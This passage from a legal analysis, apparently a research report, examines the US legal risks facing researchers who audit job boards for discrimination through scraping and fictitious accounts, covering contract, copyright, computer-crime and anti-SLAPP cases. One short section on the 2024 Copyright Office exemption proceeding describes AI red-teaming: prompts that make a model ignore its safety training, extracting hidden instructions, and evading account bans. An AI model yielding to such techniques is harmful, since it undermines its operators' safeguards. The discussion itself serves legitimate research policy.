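Under Indeed's terms, the two sides must try to settle for 45 days before arbitrating. The arbitrator's decision is final, with very limited court review, and the documents the two sides exchange stay confidential. Only job seekers can opt out, so a team that runs searches from an employer account has to arbitrate. Arbitration could spare researchers an expensive public trial, but a researcher who wins will probably not set a precedent.

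The job board may care more about stopping the study than about money. It could seek an injunction that bars the team from collecting more data from the site and requires it to delete what it already has. Deletion could be the most damaging remedy for a researcher, because other scientists could no longer check the results, and a journal that requires authors to keep their data might reject the paper. Before granting an injunction, a judge normally considers whether money would be an adequate remedy, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest requires. A researcher with an unpublished discrimination audit has a stronger public-interest argument than a company that sells contact details.

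If a board closes the test accounts, the researcher may lose others too. The job board Indeed may restrict any account it suspects is associated with the same person, which could include the researcher's own job-search profile. Glassdoor also warns that people who break Indeed's rules may lose access to Glassdoor. Its applications go through Indeed, and users can log in to both sites with one account.

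### LinkedIn's suits against data sellers

LinkedIn's recent cases show that a defendant who settles can still lose access to the site and the data it collected. In September 2026, a California federal judge finalised an agreement that permanently bars two software companies from LinkedIn and requires them to destroy the data they had taken. Law360's *LinkedIn Secures Ban On Sweeping Data Scraping Operations* reports that LinkedIn had accused the companies of "industrial-scale" scraping of millions of profiles.

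LinkedIn had brought similar cases. In January 2025 it sued Proxycurl, which sold data about LinkedIn members, and Proxycurl shut down that July. LinkedIn sued ProAPIs in October 2025, alleging that the company used more than a million fake accounts to collect members' data, which it then sold.

Unlike an academic team, these defendants sold personal information about real people, on a scale that no audit needs, and customers could use it for purposes the members never agreed to. The accountancy study would collect vacancies and then rankings, with no reason to sell either. It would use hundreds of fictitious profiles at most.

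These differences would matter much more to an injunction or the amount of damages than to whether the researchers broke the contract. LinkedIn's bans on scraping and false identities apply to anyone, and a good motive is generally no defence to breach of contract. A researcher could ask the court to refuse enforcement on public policy grounds, because the bans would prevent people from detecting illegal discrimination. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce terms that harm the public, but they have not established this as a defence for online audits.

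The September order is also weak evidence of what the law requires, because the companies agreed to it. Outside that case, it may be most useful to LinkedIn as a warning. A small research group that receives a complaint asking for the same order would have to decide whether it could afford to litigate whether LinkedIn was entitled to it.

### Copyright preemption

A researcher bound by the terms may still be able to argue that federal copyright law overrides them. Congress left facts free for anyone to copy. It also allowed fair use, which lets people copy protected work without permission for some purposes, including research. If a website could forbid all copying by contract, it could take away much of what Congress left open. Preemption can prevent this, either because the Copyright Act expressly displaces state-law rights equivalent to copyright or because a state claim would conflict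 with the Act's purposes.

Judge William Alsup relied on the second of these grounds in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* in May 2024. X had sued Bright Data in the same California court where Meta had just lost, again over the scraping and sale of public posts. Alsup separated X's complaint about access to its servers from its complaint about copying. The access claims failed partly because X had not plausibly alleged that the automated visits caused any damage (Techdirt, *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit*, 2024). He let X seek permission to add such allegations.

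X's users own the copyright in what they write, and X has only a licence to publish it. On the copying claims, Alsup concluded that X was trying to use its contract to stop copying that it had no right to stop under copyright law. ZwillGen's *How Artificial Intelligence is Shaping Web Scraping Litigation* (2026) quotes his warning that X would "entrench its own private copyright system" alongside the one Congress enacted.

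This reasoning fits job advertisements well. Employers write them, and Indeed's terms give Indeed only a "nonexclusive" licence to use them. Many details a researcher wants, such as pay and location, are facts that nobody owns. Indeed does claim to own the compilations of information on its site, and copyright can protect an original selection or arrangement of facts. But a team that extracts the pay and location from each accounting vacancy and puts them in its own spreadsheet would copy little of that arrangement.

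Appeals courts disagree about preemption, however. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM and put the listings online, although the licence in the box forbade commercial use. The appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because a contract binds only the people who accept it, while copyright binds everyone. The case is strong authority for a job board, because vacancies are about as factual as telephone listings. The appeals court for Texas had taken a similar view in *Taquino v. Teledyne Monarch Rubber* (1990), reasoning that a contract claim involves a promise and a copyright claim does not.

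The appeals court in New York ruled the other way in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a song-lyrics website, claimed that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. The court held that copyright law preempted the claim, but its order was unpublished and does not bind later panels. *ProCD*'s logic also seems weaker for websites than for boxed software. If every visitor accepts the terms by arriving, the contract binds nearly everyone who could copy the page, much as a copyright would.

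The next test of copyright preemption may be *Reddit v. Anthropic*. Reddit sued the AI company in California state court in June 2025 for scraping users' posts, and made no copyright claim because it does not own those posts. Anthropic moved the case to federal court and argued that most of Reddit's claims are in substance copyright claims. In February 2026 the companies were still disputing which court should hear the case, according to ZwillGen. Although the case concerns AI training, a ruling on preemption would matter to researchers because they also copy public material that the sites they scrape do not own.

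Copyright law doesn't preempt terms that have nothing to do with copying, such as promises not to create fake accounts or overload a server.

### Contract risk in the accountancy study

In stage one, the university team copies accounting vacancies without logging in. The board would first struggle to show that the team agreed to its terms, since nobody clicked a button. It could point to the terms linked on each page and any evidence that the team had read them. If the board sends a letter and the team keeps copying, *Verio* and *Kiwi* would support the board's claim that a contract exists.

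Even then, the terms have to cover logged-out visits, and they might not if they resemble Meta's. The team could also argue preemption, with a better chance in California than in Texas or Illinois. If it loses on every point, the damages should still be small. The greatest practical risk is an order to stop scraping and delete the data. The team could reduce that risk by assigning the scraping to people who have no account on the board and by finishing this stage before anyone opens an account for the next one.

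Stage two removes most of these defences. If the team uses 100 pairs of fictitious accountants, someone has to register 200 candidate accounts. On a board that uses clickwrap, that person accepts the terms 200 times. The fictitious accountants can't be parties to a contract, so the agreement binds the real person who clicks. The team breaks the rules on false information and multiple accounts as soon as it completes the first registrations, before it has collected any data. Recording the rankings with software would be a further breach.

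Preemption might protect the copying of a few facts from the results, but it would not excuse the false profiles. Arguing that the terms do not cover its conduct would not help the team either, because the rules against fake accounts are very clear.

In stage two, contract is a greater risk than the CFAA. To defend itself under the CFAA, the team would argue that the board let it in by giving it working accounts. The board can accept that argument and still use the same registrations to prove that the team made a contract and broke it.

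Opening the employer account in the university's name helps under the CFAA but also brings the university into the contract. Under Indeed's terms, anyone who uses the site for an employer states that they have authority to accept the terms on its behalf. A graduate student usually lacks that authority, so she would be making another false statement unless the university's lawyers or administrators had approved the account.

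The team can keep the likely damages low by paying for its subscription, using only as many profiles as the statistics require, not applying for any jobs, and deleting the profiles promptly. The profiles would still breach the terms unless the team got written permission from the board, which is the company it wants to test.

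## State computer-crime, trespass and anti-circumvention claims

Companies that sue over scraping usually plead several claims at once, so a researcher with good defenses to the CFAA and contract claims may still face others. Every state has its own computer-crime law, and some of these laws let a computer's owner sue. Companies have also sued for trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's belongings. More recently, they have used a part of copyright law that Congress passed in 1998 to stop people from breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works.

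### California's computer-access law

California's counterpart to the CFAA, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), applies to anyone who "knowingly accesses and without permission takes, copies, or makes use of any data" from a computer. Under the CFAA, the access itself must be unauthorized, but in *United States v. Christensen* (2015) the Ninth Circuit held that CDAFA requires only knowing access, followed by taking or using data without permission. The police sergeant in *Van Buren* had a valid login, but he could still have violated CDAFA if he had worked in California.

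CDAFA also sets no minimum loss. In 2010 the trial judge in *Power Ventures* let Facebook sue based on its efforts to block the company, however little they cost. The small loss that Ryanair proved against Booking.com might have been enough under California's rule. CDAFA also lets the court award legal fees, which the CFAA does not. Copying data without permission can carry up to three years in prison under CDAFA, longer than the maximum for a basic first offence under the CFAA.

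In practice, CDAFA has been less of a threat to scrapers than this suggests. The most helpful case for them is *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018). Rimini sold technical support to companies that used Oracle's software and had a right to download support files from Oracle's website. Oracle's terms banned automated downloading, but Rimini used software to download the files anyway. A jury found Rimini liable under CDAFA and a similar Nevada law. The Ninth Circuit reversed because Rimini had permission to take the files and Oracle objected only to the method.

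A team that copies public job advertisements would rely heavily on *Rimini*. The board could reply that Rimini's customers had paid for a right to download, whereas visitors to a job board are only allowed to read. That distinction is weak, since a browser has to copy a page to display it, but the facts are different enough that no court has to follow *Rimini*.

Using fictitious accounts is harder to defend, especially after a cease-and-desist letter. The Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable under both CDAFA and the CFAA for continuing after Facebook's letter. Federal judges often decide the two claims together, as in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, where both failed for the same reason. CDAFA's lack of a minimum loss requirement matters most when a team keeps using its accounts after a letter and the job board spends only $2,000 investigating. The CDAFA claim could then succeed even though the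 CFAA claim would fail.

### Texas and consent obtained by deception

Indeed is based in Austin, and its contract with US users chooses Texas law. Texas makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without the owner's "effective consent". Consent is not effective if someone obtains it by deception or uses it for a purpose other than the one the owner intended. A separate statute lets anyone injured by a knowing or intentional violation sue for damages and legal fees, again without having to show a minimum loss.

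Taken literally, this language comes close to describing a fictitious-account test. The researcher registers as an accountant who doesn't exist, then uses the account to study Indeed's site, which Indeed opens to job seekers for finding work. The Supreme Court rejected a purpose-based reading of the CFAA in *Van Buren*, but that decision does not control how Texas judges read a Texas statute.

The researcher still has some defenses. Texas defines deception as creating a false impression likely to affect another person's judgment, and the researcher can argue that no one exercises judgment when a sign-up page admits everyone. This argument is weaker for employer accounts that staff review by hand. The board must also show an injury, which is difficult if the profiles never apply for jobs and the team deletes them promptly. Logged-out copying involves no deception, though a board could still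 argue about its purpose. For a test that uses fictitious accounts, the Texas law as written is probably the more dangerous of the two.

### Trespass to chattels

A chattel is a movable possession, such as a car or a server. An owner who sues for trespass to a chattel must generally show that the interference damaged it or took away its use for a substantial time. The rule for land would be more favorable to website owners, because someone who walks across a field without permission has trespassed even if the grass is unharmed.

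In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a California district judge ordered Bidder's Edge, a company that compared auction prices, to stop searching eBay with software. The company was sending about 100,000 requests a day, at most 1.53% of eBay's traffic. The judge reasoned that if he allowed this, others would do the same and their combined load could slow the site.

In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that trespass to chattels requires harm to the computers themselves. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six rounds of emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. He continued after Intel asked him to stop, and got around its attempt to block him. Intel complained about the time its staff spent reading and discussing the emails. Its claim failed because that harm came from what the emails said, and they did not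 damage or slow its computers. The court read *eBay* as a case about a threatened overload.

*Hamidi* fits a discrimination audit well because the harm to a job board would come mainly from the content of the published finding. The load on its servers is trivial. A team that copies 500 pages a night makes 0.5% as many requests as Bidder's Edge did, so the board could claim a threat to its service only by predicting that many others would do the same. X did not plausibly allege such harm even against Bright Data, which scrapes far more than any university team.

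*Hamidi* is California law, and courts elsewhere can be more favorable to website owners. In *Register.com v. Verio*, the Second Circuit upheld an injunction for trespass to chattels partly because other companies might copy Verio's daily queries. The Ninth Circuit also said in *hiQ* that a scraped company might still bring this claim. Even so, researchers running a low-volume audit are very unlikely to lose on it unless a programming error floods the site with requests. Limiting the scraper's speed is an easy way to guard against that.

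### Section 1201 and anti-bot systems

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits getting around a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A password on an online film library is a typical example. At least some appeals courts do not require the owner to prove that anyone infringed its copyright. The section also prohibits supplying tools designed to get around such measures, which could matter to researchers who publish their software.

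The dispute over scraping is whether systems that try to tell people from software count as measures protected by anti-circumvention law. These systems usually guard pages that anyone can read in a browser. The measure must also operate with the copyright owner's authority, which is a problem for websites that mostly display other people's writing.

The question matters because statutory damages can be large. In its suit against SerpApi, Google asked for between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. If the accountancy team evaded a job board's anti-bot system for 500 pages a night over 30 nights, and a court counted every page separately, the 15,000 acts would cost between $3 million and $37.5 million. The board would not have to prove that it had lost money. A judge might well count fewer acts. A nonprofit university can avoid damages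 entirely by proving that it had no reason to think it was breaking the law, but that would be hard after a detailed letter from the board.

### Google v. SerpApi

SerpApi, a company of about 42 people, sends Google automated searches disguised as those of ordinary users and sells the results, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Google sued it in California in December 2025 for getting around SearchGuard, Google's anti-bot system.

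On July 20, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's complaint, PPC Land reported. The claims over search results with no copyrighted content failed as a matter of law, and Google could not refile them. It could refile the claims over results that included a copyrighted item in a Knowledge Panel, the information box that Google displays for some searches. According to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*, the judge dismissed those claims because Google had not plausibly alleged that SearchGuard operated with the copyright owners' authority.

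Google filed an amended complaint on August 10 that dropped its theories about Shopping and Maps results and added terms from its licences with content owners. The judge dismissed that version too, on November 9. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, reports that she gave Google until November 30 to amend again with the missing details about licences, ownership and specific content, or the case would end for good. She has not ruled that SerpApi's scraping is lawful.

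### Reddit's parallel suit

Reddit has done better so far with a claim about the same anti-bot system. In October 2025 it sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two others in New York over Reddit posts that appear in Google's results. Reddit alleged that Perplexity used SerpApi's tool to collect the posts for its answer engine.

Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a ruling that let most of Reddit's section 1201 claims proceed. SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard could not "control access" to text that anyone can read. The judge disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a face-recognition lock that opens a front door for residents but not for visitors. The judge also found it plausible that excerpts of several sentences are original enough for copyright.

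The court distinguished Google's case because Reddit had alleged specific terms in its agreement with Google that restricted the use of its content and required protection against unauthorized access. A broad authorization from copyright owners to control access was enough, even if they had not approved SearchGuard by name. The court dismissed two of Reddit's state-law claims as preempted by copyright law, as Mealey's *Judge* (2026) also reports.

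The ruling assumes that Reddit's allegations are true, so Reddit still has to prove them. But it weakens the argument that a page open to every human visitor must also be open to software. That argument holds under *hiQ* and the CFAA but may fail under section 1201.

### Whether job advertisements are protected

Under the July ruling in Google's case, a job board could not base a claim on a list of bare facts, such as pay and location. The employer's job description is probably copyrightable, and the New York court's treatment of Reddit excerpts suggests that even a short extract on a search page could support a claim.

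A job board's harder task is to show that it has employers' authority to protect their advertisements from scraping. The job board Indeed has only a nonexclusive licence to the advertisements, which puts it in roughly Google's position. A board could fix this fairly easily by adding a clause in which employers grant it that authority.

The researcher's best protection is to avoid bypassing technical barriers. A program that opens public pages slowly and stops when the site blocks it has not circumvented any. In December 2025, a New York judge ruled in litigation against OpenAI that ignoring a robots.txt file does not violate section 1201 either, according to Barry Sookman's (2025) summary. The file contains a request that software stay away, but it does not block access.

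Logged-out copying is the safer stage of the accountancy study under the CFAA and contract law, but it could violate section 1201 if the team disguises its software to defeat a block. Using the fictitious accounts probably would not violate section 1201, because most district courts have refused to treat the use of valid login details as circumvention, even when the user had no right to use them (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). A section 1201 claim is unlikely to succeed against a low-volume audit that respects blocks, but the possible damages are much larger than for breach of contract.

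### The request for a research exemption

Every three years, the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let researchers study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, which organises security testing, and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, wanted the exemption to cover other harmful outputs too. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of the research. Associations of app developers and copyright owners opposed the petition.

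The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommended refusing the proposed exemption, and the Librarian of Congress followed her recommendation in October 2024. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but objected that section 1201 was not what prevented it. AI companies control their own services and can close a researcher's account whatever copyright law allows. A lawyer for copyright owners had likewise argued at the hearing that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations".

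She also thought that most of the conduct fell outside section 1201. Opening a new account after a ban uses valid login details, so it does not bypass an access control. Slowing requests to stay within a rate limit is closer to obeying the limit than evading it. Even switching network addresses did not appear to be covered, on the evidence she had. Prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training are processed like any other prompt.

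The exemption's supporters offered weak evidence that section 1201 itself had hindered research. They described researchers' fear of the law but named no project that anyone had abandoned because of it. In one of their examples, the image-generation company Midjourney banned a researcher, who opened two more accounts and finished the study. The record contained no sign of a section 1201 claim against him. The Register also worried that an exemption could imply that similar research outside its terms was illegal.

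The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed. It accepted that the law did not cover new accounts or request limits, but thought that tricking a model into revealing its hidden instructions could count as circumvention. It also gave more weight than the Register did to researchers' statements that the law deterred them. NTIA proposed treating discriminatory output as a "security flaw", which would have brought some bias research under the existing exemption for security testing. The Register declined, partly because nobody had asked to expand that exemption through the required process.

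The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the Register's reasoning "actually good news", and it helps auditors of job boards more than the exemption would have. The Register had narrowed the proposal to generative AI services because supporters gave no examples of blocked research on other systems, so the exemption would not have covered an ordinary ranking algorithm. Her analysis of accounts applies to any website. However, courts do not have to follow it, and the court in the Reddit case took a broader view of what counts as controlling access than she did when she discussed blocks on network addresses.

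The existing exemption for text and data mining lets university researchers unlock only works that their institution owns or has licensed without a time limit. It therefore does not cover job advertisements that the university has merely viewed on a website.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the office grouped the next round's requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes on October 28, 2026. Supporters' evidence is due on December 7, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. The Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for medical device repair, which needs a fuller review. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The deadline for proposing a new exemption passed on August 24, 2026, so researchers whose work fits none of the ten classes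 will have to wait for the following round.

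## Lawsuits, threats and account closures against researchers

No job board or hiring-software company appears to have sued a researcher over a discrimination audit, and none is publicly known to have threatened to. Social media companies have both sued and threatened to sue people studying hate speech, political advertising and other subjects, so most of the evidence on how companies react comes from those disputes.

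A lack of public reports of legal threats or account closures would be weak evidence that job boards tolerate audits. People who receive legal letters often keep them private, and a company can close an account without anyone outside learning why. Christian Sandvig, whose 2021 lecture Urman and colleagues discuss, thinks platforms rarely notice audits. Job boards may also avoid suing over a finding of discrimination because they could have to hand over evidence about their own rankings.

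The closest comparison outside hiring is probably a study of Airbnb. In 2015, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky sent booking requests from invented guests to about 6,400 hosts, who were roughly 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. Airbnb responded by adopting a new anti-discrimination policy and did not sue the researchers.

### X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

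On July 31, 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that reports on hate speech and disinformation. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed all four claims in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* on March 25, 2024, writing that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech".

CCDH had collected some of its data with SNScrape, a program that runs searches through Twitter's own search function. It used the program to gather 9,615 public tweets for a February 2023 report, "Toxic Twitter". The tweets came from ten accounts that Elon Musk had reinstated after buying the company, and CCDH estimated that those accounts would bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising. CCDH had opened a Twitter account in 2019 and accepted terms that banned scraping without consent. According to Courthouse News, its lawyer told the court that running searches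 was not scraping.

CCDH also used Brandwatch, a social media analysis service with a licence to X's data, without being a customer. X alleged that the European Climate Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit and Brandwatch customer, had shared its login with CCDH since 2021. CCDH used Brandwatch for a report on twelve prominent opponents of vaccines and for an article disputing Musk's statement that hate speech had fallen.

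| Claim | What X objected to | Why it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of contract | Scraping tweets | No damages that X could recover |
| CFAA | Using the borrowed Brandwatch login | No technological loss |
| Interfering with X's contract with Brandwatch, and inducing a breach of it | Using the borrowed Brandwatch login | CCDH did not cause a breach, and the damages came from its speech |

X wanted at least "tens of millions of dollars" for lost advertising. It said at least eight companies had paused spending after seeing CCDH's publications and at least five more had put planned campaigns on hold.

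### California's anti-SLAPP law

CCDH relied on California's anti-SLAPP law, which targets "strategic lawsuits against public participation". It lets a defendant ask a judge to strike a claim early if the claim arises from speech on a public issue or from conduct that furthers it. The plaintiff must then show a reasonable probability of winning. A defendant who succeeds can recover legal fees.

X argued that it was suing over data security and that CCDH's speech was irrelevant. Breyer held that gathering data for a report furthers speech even if the researcher gathers it improperly, so a company cannot escape the law by complaining only about the scraping. He treated whether CCDH had broken a contract as relevant only to X's chances of winning.

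The anti-SLAPP law is a state law that does not apply to federal claims, so CCDH had to defeat the CFAA claim under the ordinary rules. Texas has its own version, but the federal appeals court for Texas held in 2019 that the Texas law does not apply in federal court.

### Why X could not recover lost advertising under the contract

A company that proves a breach of contract can recover only losses that the other side could have foreseen when they made the contract. The classic case is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, decided in England in 1854. A carrier was late delivering a mill owner's broken shaft. The owner could not recover the profits he lost while the mill stood idle, because he had never told the carrier that the mill could not run without the shaft.

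Breyer applied the same rule to CCDH, which had accepted Twitter's terms in 2019, before Musk bought the company. Twitter had by then banned many of the people CCDH later wrote about. CCDH could not have foreseen that a new owner would reinstate them, that CCDH would report on this, and that advertisers would leave as a result. X argued that its terms warned users that its policies could change. Breyer answered that this argument would make any policy change foreseeable and the foreseeability requirement meaningless.

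He also noted that contract law generally does not compensate for damage to reputation. X's lawyers had conceded at the hearing that X had not alleged any loss it would have suffered if CCDH had scraped the tweets and published nothing.

### The First Amendment limit on damages

Judge Breyer also gave a constitutional reason. He thought X, which did not sue for defamation, wanted compensation for harm to its reputation without having to meet the constitutional standard for defamation. Under that standard, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

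He relied partly on *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999), which parallels job-board audits in that television reporters used false résumés to get jobs at a supermarket chain. They then secretly filmed how it handled food. The federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, refused to let the chain recover its lost sales or the fall in its share price, because the broadcast had caused those losses. The chain kept an award of $2 for the reporters' trespass and disloyalty.

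Some losses do not depend on publication. In *Planned Parenthood v. Newman* (2022), anti-abortion activists used false identification to enter conferences and secretly record staff. The Ninth Circuit allowed Planned Parenthood to recover money it spent on security, because it would probably have spent that money even if nobody had released the recordings. X's contract claim included no comparable losses, since all the losses it alleged came from advertisers' reactions to the report.

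X's main precedent is *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991). Two newspapers promised a source anonymity and then named him, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court let him sue over the broken promise without proving defamation. Judge Breyer distinguished the case because the newspapers broke their promise by publishing the name, whereas CCDH's alleged breach was complete before it published anything.

For the accountancy study, the constitutional argument is more useful than the foreseeability argument. CCDH joined Twitter years before it wrote "Toxic Twitter", but the university team would open its accounts specifically to test for discrimination and publish the results, so it could hardly argue that bad publicity for the board was unforeseeable. The team could still argue that customers left because of what it published and that the board must prove defamation to recover that loss.

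Like Planned Parenthood's security costs, the cost of finding and removing the fictitious accountants would exist even if the team never published. The reasoning in X's case therefore protects researchers from a ruinous claim for lost business but gives them much less help against a claim for the cost of 40 hours of an engineer's time.

### X's investigation costs and the borrowed login

At the hearing, X offered to add new losses to its contract claim. It said that staff had spent at least dozens of hours working out what CCDH had scraped, and that new defences against scraping had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars. Breyer refused. CCDH had taken public tweets, and its report explained which tool it used and how many tweets it collected, so there was little to investigate. He distinguished this from commercial scraping on a scale that can overload servers, and he suspected that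 X wanted to prolong the case to make CCDH spend more.

CCDH's openness worked both ways. X quoted the same passage of the report as proof that CCDH had broken the ban on scraping.

The CFAA claim concerned only CCDH's use of a borrowed login to Brandwatch. X alleged more than $5,000 in investigation costs and legal fees, but CCDH had logged in to Brandwatch's servers, not X's, and X did not allege that CCDH had altered or deleted any data. Legal fees also did not count as technological harm. The judge did not decide whether using a borrowed login makes access unauthorized. Job boards usually store their data on their own servers, so this part of the ruling would protect a researcher who borrowed an employer's password less than it protected CCDH.

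X's two remaining claims required that CCDH caused Brandwatch to break its contract with X. X did not allege that CCDH had persuaded Brandwatch to do anything. Any failure by Brandwatch to keep the data secure came before CCDH's access and made that access possible.

The judge did not decide whether CCDH had broken the terms, or whether a company may forbid researchers to scrape. The ruling is therefore narrower than the claim EFF's executive director, Cindy Cohn, made in a statement released by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University. She said the First Amendment and the anti-SLAPP law protect anyone who scrapes public websites and publishes newsworthy information about the data.

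### The appeal

X appealed to the Ninth Circuit in case No. 24-2643. MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers* reports that X's opening brief called the dispute a "garden-variety contract- and tort-law case" and described CCDH as an activist group that set out to damage X's business, not to report news. MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024) quotes X's later objection that the judge had converted its claims into "a claim X never pleaded".

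X has a strong argument that researchers must keep their promises like everyone else. *Cohen* holds that the First Amendment does not excuse the press from laws that apply to everyone, and under contract law the reason for breaking an agreement usually doesn't matter. X also says it lost revenue, not just reputation, and spent money investigating a security breach. MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers* quotes X's conclusion that the First Amendment "simply does not apply".

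A loss can be both financial and reputational, which is a difficulty for X. Food Lion could also have counted its lost sales. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), the ACLU, ACLU of Northern California, Electronic Frontier Foundation and Knight First Amendment Institute add that X would have had no damages to claim if CCDH had praised it. They answer X's point that CCDH intended the harm by saying that, under Supreme Court precedent, ill will alone is not actual malice.

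The Ninth Circuit heard argument on September 30, 2026, three years after X filed the suit. One judge questioned X's theory of contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their votes. The court had not ruled by December 4, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's case page, *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*.

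The court's reasons may matter as much as the result. If it rules for CCDH only because the losses were unforeseeable in 2019, companies could rewrite their terms to warn users about the costs of scraping, or set a fixed charge, as X has since done. Companies would find it much harder to avoid a First Amendment ruling by changing their terms.

### Whether terms that suppress speech are void

The civil-liberties groups also make a broader argument, which the district court did not rule on. California courts will not enforce a contract term if a public policy against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcement. The groups argue that the First Amendment, California's constitution and the anti-SLAPP law all show a policy of protecting speech on public matters. They conclude that a ban on scraping is void when a company uses it against research that enables such speech.

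The groups cite cases in which courts refused to enforce agreements not to report a securities violation, not to testify and not to run for public office. These precedents are useful but not close, because each agreement directly stopped someone from speaking or taking part in public life, while a ban on scraping restricts how people collect information and leaves them free to write about whatever they can see. The groups answer that scraping is part of making the speech, relying on *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* (2010), in which the Ninth Circuit refused to separate the process of tattooing from the finished tattoo. But that case concerned a city government's ban on tattoo parlours, whereas CCDH had accepted a private company's terms.

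This argument may suit a discrimination audit better than it suits CCDH's research. Legislatures have expressly prohibited hiring discrimination, so a researcher could cite a specific policy that the ban on scraping obstructs, as well as the general value of public debate. But the groups wrote only about collecting public information. A court that accepted their argument could still enforce a ban on fictitious accounts, which involve deception and are used in almost every test that isolates the effect of race or gender.

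### X's suits against Media Matters

In November 2023, the media watchdog Media Matters reported that X had shown major brands' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued in Texas within days. The suit was about the report itself, whereas X had sued CCDH over how it got its data, even though X had called CCDH's reports misleading too.

X also sued in other countries. Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters’ Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025) reports that X pursued defamation claims in several places for 15 months before Media Matters tried to move them all to San Francisco under a contract clause on where disputes are heard. Varona's *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (2025) reports that a California judge blocked the Irish case, but the Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction because Media Matters had waited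 too long. A researcher who wants to use such a clause should invoke it as soon as they are sued.

### Facebook and NYU's Ad Observatory

Companies have more often acted without suing. In 2020 Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, computer scientists at New York University, released Ad Observer, a browser extension that let volunteers send them copies of the political ads they saw on Facebook. The researchers published the results on a site called the Ad Observatory.

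In October 2020, less than three weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook wrote to the New York University researchers who ran Ad Observer, a browser extension that collected political advertisements from volunteers' Facebook feeds. It demanded that they shut down the extension and delete the data by November 30, saying that its terms banned bulk automated collection and that it had to protect users' privacy. The researchers refused. In August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its archive of political advertisements and to CrowdTangle, a tool for measuring how widely posts spread.

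Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not installed it, and that the company was following a privacy programme required by a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order. Edelson and McCoy replied that these people were advertisers, whose names appear publicly on their advertisements. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends.

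Facebook soon acknowledged that the FTC's order had not required it to disable the accounts. The FTC still objected to how Facebook had used the order. Two days after the closures, Samuel Levine, a senior FTC official, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

The privacy concern had a precedent in an academic's Facebook app that collected data on millions of people whose friends had used it. The academic passed the data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But concern about that kind of collection is a poor reason to stop people from recording advertisements. Similarly, a job board has a much better privacy argument against a team that copies job seekers' résumés than against one that copies vacancies.

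Facebook never sued Edelson and McCoy. Their extension ran in volunteers' browsers and did not depend on their own accounts, so disabling those accounts could not stop it. If a team tests a job board with its own fictitious accounts, however, the board could stop the test by closing them.

### AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project

AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, studied Instagram with a similar extension, which about 1,500 volunteers installed from 2020 onwards. Early results suggested that Instagram favoured photographs of partly undressed people. Pictures of women in swimwear or underwear were 54% more likely than expected to appear in volunteers' feeds, and pictures of bare-chested men were 28% more likely.

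Facebook, which owns Instagram, asked AlgorithmWatch for a meeting in May 2021. It said the project broke its ban on automated collection and also European data-protection law, because the extension collected posts by people who had not agreed to take part. According to AlgorithmWatch, the company said it would have to move to "more formal engagement" if they could not resolve the matter. The group took this as a threat to sue. It ended the project that July and deleted the data, saying an organisation of its size could not risk a court case against Facebook.

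AlgorithmWatch answered the privacy complaint by citing its published source code, which showed that its server deleted data about other users as soon as it arrived. Facebook denied that it had threatened to sue. Both accounts could be honest, since a small organisation may hear a threat in words that a company meant as an invitation to negotiate. The study ended either way, and no court examined Facebook's claims.

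### Spotify and Reddit

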